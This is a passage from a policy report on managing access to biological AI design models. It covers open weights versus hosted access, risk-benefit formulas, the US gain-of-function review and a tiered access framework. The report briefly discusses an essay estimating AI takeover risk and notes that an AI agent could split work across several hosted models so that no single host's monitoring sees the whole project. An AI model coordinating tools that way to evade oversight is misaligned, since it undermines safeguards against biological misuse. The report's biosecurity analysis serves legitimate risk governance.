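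| Researchers with few resources or no institution | Free use, computing power, fair approval | Mixed: no gatekeeper, but no help either | Poor if they cannot prove who they are | Good if free and open to them | Poor |
| Vaccine and outbreak researchers | Pathogen-related functions, often urgently | Good | Good if approved beforehand | Good if approval is fast and those functions stay on | Good for established partners |

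### Method developers

Method developers need the weights to fine-tune a model and the code to connect it to other software. They may also want the training data, so that they don't test a new model on examples the old one was trained on.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 500,000 papers from all fields to measure how scientists use foundation models, which are large trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised the model in 40% of adoptions of open models, compared with 18% for closed ones. Part of that gap probably exists because scientists who plan to fine-tune a model choose one that allows it. In the other 60% of adoptions of open models, scientists used the model as it was.

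An API that allows fine-tuning would be enough for someone who wants better predictions for one family of enzymes, though Carter and Butchello suggest that hosts monitor the fine-tuning in case it adds new risks. The API wouldn't help someone who wants to redesign the model or study how it reaches its results.

People who can't get access to a model may also build their own version. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* describes how quickly open versions of closed models appear, and warns that restriction can encourage unofficial and less regulated alternatives. Researchers then spend time repeating work, and the original developer has no control over the copy.

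### Laboratory biologists

A laboratory biologist usually has a question about a particular gene or protein and wants a prediction to test in an experiment. Open weights may be of little use to a biologist who has never installed this kind of software.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between availability and accessibility. A model is available if its developer has released it, and accessible if people can actually use it. Accessibility depends on three things:

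- resourcing, meaning the computers and money needed to run the model
- technical usability, which includes the user's skills and the quality of the interface
- utility, meaning whether the model's capabilities suit what the user wants to do

Their examples are large language models. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, but running it takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each. That comes to about $200,000 before the cost of the servers.

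Most biological models are far smaller, so in biology the barrier is more often a lack of skill, which a good web interface can largely overcome. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said that Galaxy Hub, a collection of hosted tools for analysing biological data, had widened access in this way.

A simpler interface also helps malicious people with poor computer skills, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. Hosting a risky model without monitoring it could therefore be worse than posting code that few people can run.

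A developer can withhold a model's weights and still reach many users through a website. This accessibility is not evidence that withholding the weights helps anyone, though it is sometimes treated as such, because a developer can publish the weights and run a website as well. The best reason to prefer hosting alone is still the control it gives the host.

### Peer reviewers and replicators

Peer reviewers need to try a model on examples its developers did not choose. Researchers trying to replicate a published result need the exact version of the model that produced it, perhaps years later.

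Open weights suit both communities. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* notes that other people can, in principle, retrieve published weights and run them again, although an exact repeat may also require the same settings, software and hardware. If a model is hosted instead, the host can change it without telling anyone. The host can also place filters between the user and the model, so a reviewer who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model or the filter caused it.

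*Assessing the reproducibility of a bioimage analysis workflow characterising tissue flow* describes an attempt to repeat an analysis of fruit fly tissue when the trained model was missing. The original team had not deposited the model in a public repository, and nobody replied when the replicators emailed several of the original authors and posted a question beside the code. The model was missing for reasons unrelated to security. Replicators would be in the same position if the developer of a hosted model moved on or ran out of money.

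Hosts can reduce the problem by keeping old versions and labelling every output with the version that produced it. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard for such records, which would also include the user's inputs and the tool's operations. The same records could help investigators trace a harmful design. The European Bioinformatics Institute is piloting a repository that links models to the data used to build and test them (*EMBL’s European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2025*).

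Peer reviewers sometimes need more access to a model than its host normally offers. The reviewers of AlphaFold 3 did not get its code, and other scientists protested publicly. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review as a legitimate reason for access whenever possible. A journal could vouch for its reviewers without giving the developer their names.

### Biosecurity researchers

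Biosecurity researchers test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards work. The access they need depends on the test. Maiwald and colleagues needed to be able to train the models further to find out that fine-tuning undoes data filtering. Someone testing whether a host notices suspicious requests needs an account on the hosted service, and the weights would not help.

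Developers can keep a model's weights private and invite a few trusted testers. But Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing testers by field of expertise may exclude people who would make unexpected contributions. A developer might also prefer testers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

Detailed test results can be an information hazard, like the names left out of the Global Risk Index. Aveggio and colleagues recommend publishing general performance scores and sharing the most sensitive findings only with vetted people.

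Some biosecurity researchers also have to restrict access to their own work. Carter and Butchello describe a small organisation that built a tool to test the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. It wanted other specialists to examine the tool, but worried that someone could misuse it. The organisation was considering identity checks and signed agreements for users, which it expected would require staff time and perhaps legal fees.

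### Companies with confidential designs

A company that uses a hosted model may have to send the host an unpublished drug design. The logs a host uses to spot misuse can also show what the company is working on. Solaiman and colleagues list surveillance and the leaking of sensitive inputs among the risks of APIs. A company can avoid both risks by running the weights on its own computers, if the licence allows commercial use.

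Some companies can use a hosted model even when they need confidentiality. Businesses such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap already sell access to hosted biological tools. A host can also set up a separate system for one customer, or let the customer use the weights in a protected environment that prevents downloading. These arrangements cost more, which matters less to a large drug company than to a start-up. With either arrangement, the developer must also decide how much monitoring to give up for the customer's privacy.

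### Researchers with few resources or no institution

Open weights are very useful to a researcher at a little-known institution because nobody has to approve the download. If the model is hosted instead, the host supplies the computers. Which advantage matters more depends on whether the host charges for use and whom it lets in.

According to Carter and Butchello, the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at established, wealthy institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a new laboratory may have no publications, well-known employer or institutional email address, yet still have a good reason to use a model. Some services also block whole countries, however good an applicant's reasons are. The experts Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a person, not an automated system, to review applications, and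 another wanted free or cheap access for all legitimate users.

Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found biological AI tools from 76 countries. Staff who know only their own country's universities would therefore struggle to judge many applicants for access.

Poorer countries also have an interest in preventing misuse, so equity is not simply an argument for openness. NTI's *Risky Business* urges the Global South to push for international regulation and for risk assessments in the countries where developers build AI models, partly because some of the risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries.

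Some researchers may avoid a hosted model even if they qualify to use it. One of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. International users might also find it hard to join a platform run by the US government. These are a few people's impressions, and nobody has measured how common the fear is. The host could not measure it from its records, because people who are afraid to apply never appear in them. An independent host might reassure some of these researchers, especially if it kept users' identities separate from the record of their requests to the model.

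### The case against managed access

Rivera (2025) makes the opposing case in detail in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organisation. Rivera accepts that hosting has clear security advantages but concludes that managed access is not the most appropriate control for current tools.

One objection is that an API makes a model much less useful to people who want to improve it or combine it with other software, a problem that hosted fine-tuning only partly solves. Rivera also expects restriction to waste effort, citing OpenFold, an open recreation of AlphaFold 2.

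Rivera also argues that most academic groups could not afford to build and maintain a hosted service. They would have to judge which applicants to trust, with no particular training for it, and their mistakes could make access to science less equal. The case studies that Carter and Butchello collected support the point about cost. Smaller organisations mentioned cloud computing and legal fees, while American national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and staff.

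This is a strong argument against making each academic group run its own access scheme, but a weaker one against hosting in general, because someone else could pay. Rivera suggests that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models if future evaluations justify restricting them. That would solve the cost problem, but scientists who are afraid to identify themselves to the government might stay away.

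The most basic objection is that biological tools lack agreed threat models. Without them, Rivera argues, it is unclear which models need restriction, who should manage them and who should have access. The Global Risk Index came out the same month as Rivera's paper, and NTI's framework followed in January 2026. Both offer ways to sort models by risk, but neither includes tests that reliably show where a particular model belongs.

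The two camps are closer than they seem. Rivera took part in the project behind NTI's framework and interviewed Carter for the EBRC paper. Rivera expects models that may need tighter control to appear in the near to medium term, while Carter and Butchello would leave the least risky models completely open. The camps differ most over models between these extremes. One of NTI's examples of a low-risk model is a general model that was trained on a wide range of protein or genome sequences but has not been validated in a laboratory. NTI would let anyone use it through an API but would give the weights only to identifiable, legitimate users. Rivera's reasoning implies that it should be left open. Method developers often build on such models, so even a light restriction could affect a lot of later work.

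### What open release has produced

Most claims about the benefits of openness rest on examples, but researchers have measured the effects of AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind released its code in 2021 and worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to publish a free database, which grew to more than 200 million predicted protein structures.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed about 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold 2 with other work in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimentally determined structures and published 2.5% more papers. Clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite papers linked to AlphaFold 2. Patents were also more likely to cite work that built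 on it, but the same was true of other leading methods.

These are associations, and more productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold 2. The analysis also treats citations as a sign of use, which probably exaggerates how many people relied on the model. Google DeepMind funded the work, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

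*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% of which had an experimentally determined structure before AlphaFold 2. A predicted structure added little for that 8% but was new information for the rest. If the predictions helped, research on the previously unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021.

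Hill and Stein estimated that papers about unsolved proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to papers about solved proteins, depending on how they counted papers, and that this relative increase reached 35–40% by 2024. For example, if papers about solved proteins rose by 10% and papers about unsolved proteins by 34%, the relative increase would be about 22% (1.34 / 1.10 ≈ 1.22). Hill and Stein found no matching increase in early drug testing, perhaps because scientists must first learn what these proteins do.

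Hill and Stein also found that the overall rate at which scientists solved structures by experiment had barely changed, so some of the 45–49% difference probably comes from who adopted AlphaFold 2 rather than from what it did for them. But the predictions did change how scientists worked. By the end of the study, scientists using one common technique had started from an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures they solved that had no close experimental relative.

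Hill and Stein mainly measured the value of free predictions, which are outputs, so these results are weak evidence for open weights. A developer could publish a database of predictions and keep the weights private. The study can't show how much researchers would lose that way, because Google DeepMind released the model at about the same time as the first predictions. It also doesn't count the new models that people built from AlphaFold 2.

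A database also helps with access decisions because the developer can check each prediction before publishing it. Google DeepMind and its partner left viral proteins out of their database for safety reasons. The best evidence on the benefits of openness therefore has almost no bearing on the models that cause the most concern.

### Vaccine and outbreak researchers

Vaccine researchers want to know which parts of a virus the immune system will recognise and how the virus might change to escape it. During an outbreak, they may need answers within days, and may need to fine-tune a model on sequences from a virus discovered after the model was trained.

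The functions researchers need from a model are often the ones that make it risky. Hanke and colleagues point out that a model able to design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus attach more strongly to human cells. The models that would help most against a dangerous pathogen are often the ones that contain the most information about it, so a model with a high risk score may also offer an unusually large benefit.

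Data filtering also affects research groups unevenly. Rivera reports that filtering the training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, had little effect on general performance but made the model much worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses. This would hardly matter to an enzyme engineer, but it would make the model much less useful to a vaccine researcher who needs those predictions.

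The number of users doesn't measure the loss from restricting access to a model. A pathogen model may have only a few dozen serious users, but if it brings a vaccine forward by a month during a pandemic, people who have never heard of the model will benefit too.

Controlled access can preserve some of that benefit. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes that approved researchers work with high-risk data in trusted research environments, which are secure computing systems where the host monitors use and checks results before they leave. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to building a platform that gives broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello also describe an international vaccine collaboration that expects to need to vet users from around the world and is still working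 out how to do so while complying with export controls and rules on human genome data.

Speed is harder to preserve when access is managed. One American national laboratory keeps a detailed model of how epidemics spread and runs it only when a federal agency asks. Each full run takes so much computing power that agencies use the model less than they otherwise would. If a pathogen model were run the same way, requests could back up during an outbreak, when the model would be most useful.

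A host can set aside computing power for emergencies and approve research teams in advance, but it can't pre-approve a team that nobody expected to need the model, such as a hospital laboratory in the first city where a new disease appears.

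## How can risk and benefit be weighed against each other?

A developer choosing an access level must compare the benefits of wider access with the risk it adds. A risk score isn't enough for this because it only ranks models against each other, and Zakaria leaves cost–benefit analysis to future versions of the Global Risk Index. The most direct method is to express benefits and harms in the same unit, such as money, and subtract the harms from the benefits.

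### The formula

For an access level *a*, the net value per year is:

V(a) = ΣB(a) − Δp(a) × H − K(a)

- ΣB(a) is the sum of the benefits to each research community, including the benefits that its work brings to other people.
- Δp(a) is the added probability, per year, that someone uses the model to cause serious harm.
- H is the size of that harm.
- K(a) is the yearly cost of running the access scheme.

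Withholding the model has a net value of zero, so V(a) measures how much better or worse an access level is than no outside use.

The added probability reflects the model's marginal risk. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) assesses this by comparing each misuse scenario with and without AI. AI raises the risk if it makes the harm more likely or more severe, unless a fall in one outweighs the rise in the other. Walsh concludes that chatbots probably raise the risk at some steps, but that a risk manager can't easily judge whether the increase is acceptable because nobody knows how large it is.

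A benefit is a reason to release a model openly only if safer forms of access can't provide it. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, apply a similar rule from medical ethics to risky virus experiments, requiring that the benefits offset the risks and be unachievable by safer means. If hosted access already gives laboratory biologists everything they need, they would benefit no more from open release, so their benefit is not a reason to prefer it.

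### The break-even probability

A developer can't measure the added probability directly, but can work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the choice is between hosted access and open weights. Open weights are better if the extra benefit and the savings on running costs exceed the extra expected harm. The two options are equal when:

break-even added probability = (extra benefit + savings) ÷ size of the harm

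In an invented example, open weights would be worth $20 million a year more to researchers than hosted access and would save $1 million a year in running costs. The harm, if it happened, would cost $1 trillion. Open weights would then break even with hosted access if they raised the annual probability of the harm by $21 million ÷ $1 trillion, or 2.1 in 100,000. The developer should release the weights if the increase is smaller than that and host the model if it is larger.

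If the harm were ten times larger, the break-even probability would be ten times smaller, at 2.1 in a million a year.

A full comparison covers every access level. The figures in this table are also invented, and they match the example above.

| Access level | Benefits per year | Running costs | Added probability per year | Expected harm per year | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators only | $10 million | $0.5 million | 0.05 in 100,000 | $0.5 million | $9 million |
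| Hosted access | $60 million | $1 million | 0.2 in 100,000 | $2 million | $57 million |
| Weights under licence | $72 million | $0.5 million | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $61.5 million |
| Open release | $80 million | None | 4 in 100,000 | $40 million | $40 million |

Open release adds 3.8 in 100,000 more to the risk than hosted access does. This is above the break-even of 2.1 in 100,000, so hosted access is better. But licensing the weights to vetted users is better than either, and a developer who compared only open release and hosted access would miss that option. If the harm were $10 trillion, hosted access would be best, and both open release and licensing would be worse than withholding the model.

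Substitutes can also change the answer. Suppose a similar open model already gives attackers 80% of the help they would get from this one. The extra probability from open release falls from 3.8 to 0.76 in 100,000, or $7.6 million a year in expected harm. That is well below the $21 million gained from open release, so open release becomes better than hosted access. But if the substitute also gives researchers 80% of the extra benefit, open release gains them only $4 million. With the $1 million in savings, the break-even probability falls to 0.5 in 100,000, which is below 0.76, so hosted access is better again. A substitute therefore favours release only if it replaces the model more fully for attackers than for researchers.

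Yearly figures can obscure the fact that open release is permanent. Suppose researchers use the model for three years and then move to a better one, while the copies remain useful to attackers for twenty. The total gain is $63 million, so the break-even risk is 6.3 in 100,000 over the whole twenty years, or about 0.3 in 100,000 a year, roughly a seventh of the original figure. The correction would be smaller if attackers could also move to the better model, because the old copies would then add little risk.

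### Where the numbers fail

An event with a 2.1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year happens about once every 48,000 years on average. No record of past attacks could distinguish it from an event ten times as likely, yet a tenfold difference could reverse the decision about access.

Experts can't reliably fill the gap. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis for the US government, describes two estimates of the danger from laboratory accidents with modified viruses. One put expected deaths at 2,000 to 1.4 million for each year a laboratory operates. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose own experiments were in dispute, started from the same data, allowed for special safety precautions, and calculated that a laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The probability of deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because accidents leave some records,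 while misuse depends on the choices of a few unknown people.

Selgelid also uses invented numbers to show how much a decision can depend on an unlikely outcome. In this example, avoiding a risky line of research leads to 10 million expected deaths from a natural pandemic, while pursuing it leads to 9.66 million because it might improve treatments. Pursuing it therefore looks slightly better. But the 9.66 million includes a 0.06% chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion people. If that chance were 0.08%, which nobody could tell apart from 0.06%, the total would be 10.16 million and avoiding the research would look better.

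Even if they knew every probability and payoff exactly, people might reasonably reject the option with the best average. Selgelid describes a bet on one roll of a die in which the player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 on any other number. The average result is a gain of 83 cents, but most people would refuse because they can't afford the loss. Societies can also differ over how much expected benefit to give up to avoid a catastrophe.

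Benefits are also hard to count, in their case because they can be spread across many people. A gain of $20 million a year might consist of 20,000 researchers each saving $1,000 worth of work, none of whom has much reason to tell the developer. Crediting the model with every discovery that someone made while using it can also overstate the benefits. Selgelid cites the philosopher Nicholas Evans, who argues that the benefits of risky research depend on things like health systems and vaccine production, so no one should take them for granted.

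A single total also doesn't show who gains and who is put at risk. The developer gets publications and users, and researchers get a tool, but a pandemic would mostly kill people who had no say in the release. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to release too much. Selgelid discusses a stricter test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed. Scientific progress benefits some countries much more than others, so this test might rule out much ordinary research. Selgelid suggests treating fairness as a matter of degree.

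The break-even figure is still useful despite these problems. WashStable, the imaginary model for detergent enzymes, adds practically nothing to the danger, so even a small benefit justifies open release. Experts whose estimates for a pathogen model differ a hundredfold might all place it above the break-even figure. The formula is least helpful for models in between, where plausible estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

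### The gain-of-function review

The main precedent for this kind of comparison is a US review of gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger traits to study them. In October 2014 the government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice, and the National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits. The contract was worth $1.1 million and the draft ran to 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Few academic model developers could pay for a similar analysis.

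In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016), a team led by Rocco Casagrande calculated the risk of accidents by multiplying the probability of an infection outside containment, the probability that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it does. The team only partly quantified the risk of deliberate harm, and described the benefits in words.

Even for accidents, the team had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes and had to borrow figures from other industries. It therefore focused on how much riskier a modified pathogen was than the natural one, because many of the unknowns affect both equally and cancel out. For example, if a modification makes an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape control and ten times as deadly, the risk is 20 to 30 times as high.

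But 30 times a negligible risk may still be negligible. Casagrande acknowledged that such figures can show where a laboratory needs more safety measures, but not whether the benefits justify the risk. To judge that, decision-makers would need an agreed benchmark for acceptable risk, and they had none. Casagrande thought much of the dispute over these experiments came from disagreement about what the benchmark should be.

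The choice of baseline also affected the results. NSABB (2016) pointed out in its draft report that an experiment's added risk looks small when the comparison is with a very dangerous natural strain and large when it is with a mild one. A developer could similarly understate the added risk of a new model by comparing it only with the most dangerous one already online.

The weakest numbers were for deliberate harm, which matters most for access to AI models. Gryphon estimated how an outbreak might spread after an attacker had infected one or ten people, but NSABB noted that there was no way to estimate the likelihood of such an attack. For the misuse of published research, Gryphon assumed that no added risk remained once suitable methods were published, though it considered how simple those methods were. That assumption fits AI models poorly, because a model can make a published method much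 easier to use.

Gryphon made the most expensive attempt to compare risk and benefit. It identified which benefits only gain-of-function experiments could provide and which safer research could provide too, but it did not estimate how likely any benefit was or weigh the benefits against the risks. NSABB praised the work as thorough but concluded that the risks and benefits of a proposed project could not be compared directly.

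In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) drew largely on Gryphon's figures to estimate a 1.8 in 100,000 chance that ten laboratories working for ten years on an especially dangerous kind of influenza would start a pandemic. Klotz assumed that the pandemic would kill about 90 million people, which gives 1,640 expected deaths, or about 16 per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that death toll.

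Klotz also complained that the chapter on accidents gave no sources for much of its data, and that its accident rate was a guess. Gryphon knew of no infections at about 100 relevant laboratories over 20 years, so it assumed that three had gone unreported. A later paper, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, inferred from Gryphon's report that the yearly chance of an accident in US research causing a pandemic was between 0.002% and 0.1%, a 50-fold range.

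NSABB unanimously approved its final recommendations in May 2016. It proposed extra review for research likely to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and set out eight principles for deciding whether to fund it (NSABB, *Meeting Summary*, 2016). One principle was that the potential benefits must justify the risks, which left reviewers to judge how to weigh them. Another was that there must be no feasible, less risky way to answer the same scientific question equally well.

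The second principle is easier to apply to AI models because it needs no probabilities. If hosted access would serve a model's users as well as open weights, the developer needs to know only that it is safer to justify choosing it. But it is difficult to decide what counts as serving them equally well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, criticises the US health department's version of this principle because a different experiment can sometimes promote the same values. Similarly, a database of checked predictions can't do everything that a model's weights can, but it may bring much of the same medical benefit.

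The pause had drawbacks that the analysis did not capture. At the May 2016 meeting, a member of Gryphon's staff said that many researchers had stopped work because they did not know whether the pause covered it. NSABB's chair feared that the pause had discouraged young scientists from entering the field. The review did not settle the matter. In May 2025 an executive order again paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* (Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo, 2025) was still proposing ways to judge which experiments could seriously harm society.

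### A calculation that favours release

One essay attempts the whole comparison of risk and benefit, though for general-purpose models rather than biological ones. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, considers open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing such models, rather than keeping them behind good safeguards, would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year.

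Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. The author puts the COVID-19 death toll at about 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so the author must have assumed a larger increase or allowed for deadlier pandemics to reach 100,000. The author calls the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would attempt an attack.

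At $1 million to $10 million per life, the harm would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, so by this comparison releasing them would be a mistake. At the same values per life, a pandemic like COVID-19 would cost $30 trillion to $300 trillion. In the invented example above, that would lower the break-even probability to between 7 in 10 million and 7 in 100 million a year.

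The author nevertheless concludes that release is probably better overall, because it could help prevent AI systems from eventually taking control from humans. The author puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to prevent it, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. The author thinks these effects probably save more lives than the added bioterrorism would take.

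The essay does not calculate that benefit, but its other numbers show how small it could be. The author expects AI takeover and other AI risks to kill about 20% of people on average, or about 1.6 billion. Reducing that total by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives. No one could measure such a small reduction, or rule out an equally small increase. The author accepts that open weights might also speed up the development of dangerous AI, which would count against release. As in Selgelid's example, the answer therefore depends on a tiny effect on an enormous harm.

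The author does not campaign for release, however, and calls it "a large tax in blood". The author also describes it as aggressive for a company to release a model unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. The benefit of release would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. The author thinks release would probably become harmful once models could significantly speed up AI research, and thinks the same, with less certainty, about models that could significantly speed up work on new biological weapons.

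A reader of the essay compared the estimate with the historical average for epidemics, which would imply about 2.4 million deaths a year at today's population. The extra 100,000 deaths would increase that by about 4%. The reader couldn't say whether this was too high or too low. The author knew of more formal estimates but said they were not yet public.

The essay's argument doesn't transfer easily to biological models. Research on the weights of a protein-design model is unlikely to do much to prevent an AI takeover, so the essay's deciding benefit would be mostly absent. Benefits to medicine and research would have to justify the risk.

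### Rules that need fewer numbers

One alternative is to set a risk ceiling. A regulator or developer fixes the highest added probability of serious harm it will accept, then chooses the least restrictive access level that stays within that limit. The developer in the table would license the weights to vetted users if the ceiling were 1 in 100,000 a year, but would host the model if it were 0.5 in 100,000.

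A ceiling on risk removes the need to put a value on research, and it stops a developer from justifying a large risk with optimistic claims about benefits. It also gives some protection to people who never agreed to the risk. But someone still has to estimate the probability and set the ceiling, the benchmark that the gain-of-function review lacked. A ceiling can also block a model that would prevent more deaths than it caused. Below the ceiling, it allows added risk even when wider access helps hardly anyone. NSABB's principle about safer alternatives would correct that last fault by requiring the developer to show that the more open level of access achieved something the safer level could not.

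Precaution puts more weight on the worst outcome. In its most extreme form, maximin, the developer picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. This would rule out releasing almost any model that could conceivably contribute to a pandemic. But withholding a model can also have a terrible worst case, if the model would have led to a vaccine in time. Selgelid cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the strongest forms of precaution give no guidance because every option carries some serious danger.

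Sunstein's milder version applies only when the probability of a catastrophe passes a threshold, which makes it similar to a risk ceiling. Precaution can also affect who has to prove what. NSABB contrasts restricting an activity until someone shows it is safe with allowing it until someone shows it is dangerous. Requiring proof of safety for every biological model would restrict hundreds of harmless tools whose developers have no money for tests. The requirement makes more sense for the few models that an initial screening has flagged for a worrying capability, because a mistaken release of one could be catastrophic and permanent.

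Staged release starts with restricted access and widens it as evidence comes in. Its advantage is what economists call option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

Another invented example shows how large that value can be. Open weights would again bring $21 million more a year than hosted access, including the savings. There is a 95% chance that open weights add no danger and a 5% chance that they add $300 million a year in expected harm. The average added harm is $15 million a year, so immediate release looks better by $6 million a year, or $60 million over ten years.

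Now suppose the developer hosts the model for one year while it runs a test that reveals which case is true, then releases the weights only if they are safe. It loses the first year's gain but has a 95% chance of gaining $21 million a year for the next nine years, an expected gain of about $180 million. Waiting is worth about $120 million more than immediate release, before subtracting the cost of the test. Immediate release came out ahead under the formula because the formula left out the option to wait.

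The whole advantage of delaying comes from the test. If the developer learned nothing and released the weights anyway, the delay would cost $6 million and bring no benefit. The developer would learn almost nothing from a year of hosting without an attack, because even a dangerous model would probably go a year without one. To benefit from the delay, it would need tests of what the model can do, or a change in circumstances, such as better screening of DNA orders.

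NSABB favoured a similar approach for gain-of-function research. It called this planned adaptation, which means setting controls using the best information available, collecting data on how they work, and revising them. Its example was drug regulation, in which authorities keep monitoring a medicine after approving it. But a regulator can withdraw a medicine, while a developer can't withdraw an openly released model, so adaptation works for AI models only if the developer starts with the tighter level of control.

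Starting with restricted access creates a different risk, that nobody will revisit the decision. A research group may lose its funding or staff before it reconsiders, and a temporary restriction then becomes permanent by neglect. To prevent this, the developer can set a review date at the outset and state which test results would justify releasing the weights publicly.

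## How does a risk level become an access rule?

Few developers could estimate the figures needed for a full comparison of risk and benefit. A small laboratory needs something closer to a lookup table that lists, for each risk level, who may use the model and in what form. The most developed proposal of this kind is the framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Carter and colleagues had called for a written framework in 2024. Carter and Butchello then interviewed people who had run or considered managed access schemes, asked 15 experts about an early version, and held a workshop on a full draft in September 2025.

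The framework has two principles. Access should depend on the model's risk level, and developers should balance security against equitable access, so that people with a legitimate use can get the model even if their circumstances are unusual.

### The four risk levels

| Risk level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
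| 2 (low) | A general model of protein or genome sequences from across the living world, with no laboratory validation |
| 3 (medium) | A model that designs versions of one gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses |
| 4 (high) | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do |

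The level depends first on the model's misuse-relevant capability. Ideally, the developer would assess this with specialists who know how weapons programmes work, where they get stuck and what different attackers can do. Most developers don't have these specialists or the money to pay them, so Carter and Butchello offer a shorter method. The developer looks up the model's category in a list of misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index and considers how far the model could help with any of them.

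Three aggravating factors can then raise the level:

- **New experimental data.** A model trained or tested on new measurements, instead of public data, may be able to do things that no other model can. The concern is greatest when the data are about pathogens and the developer produces them on a large scale, or in repeated rounds that each improve the model.
- **Novel designs.** The model can produce working designs that are very different from anything in nature. Laboratory evidence that they work makes this more serious.
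- **Generality.** The model works across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

No single factor determines the level. The level 2 example is extremely general, but no one has confirmed its results in a laboratory. The gene-therapy model is narrow, which probably keeps it out of level 4, but evading immunity is a worrying enough ability to put it above the level 2 example.

Carter and Butchello expect fewer models at levels 3 and 4 than at the lower levels. They want developers to think about the level before training a model, while there is still time to include hosting in the project's plans.

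### The access table

Once the developer has chosen a level, the framework gives a condition for each form of access.

| Risk level | Full model (code, data and weights) | Hosted access with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the model |

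Above level 1, hosting lowers the requirement by one step. Using a level 3 model through an API requires meeting the same condition as downloading the weights of a level 2 model. The host can be less strict about whom it admits because it can supervise users afterwards and close the account of anyone it should not have admitted.

This reasoning holds only if the supervision works. Carter and Butchello make oversight a condition of all hosted access but acknowledge that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that screening a model's outputs is poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. If they are right, a host may often be unable to tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one, and hosting justifies a smaller reduction. The one-step reduction is a convention, and Carter and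 Butchello do not derive it from any measurement of how much risk supervision removes.

The discount matters most at level 2, where it removes the identity check. Some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed valued hosting with basic checks partly because it could keep out chatbots and other automated users. A level 2 model that anyone can use through an API has no such barrier. An AI agent could use several of these models in one project, which is the kind of coordination the Frontier Model Forum expects, and each host would see only its own part of the work.

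At the other end of the table, even level 4, the highest, lets outside users with a verified project have the full model, including its weights. Level 4 has no upper limit, so the same rule would apply to a future model far more dangerous than the example. Its developer could still keep the model private or share it only with collaborators, but the table offers no guidance on when to do so.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

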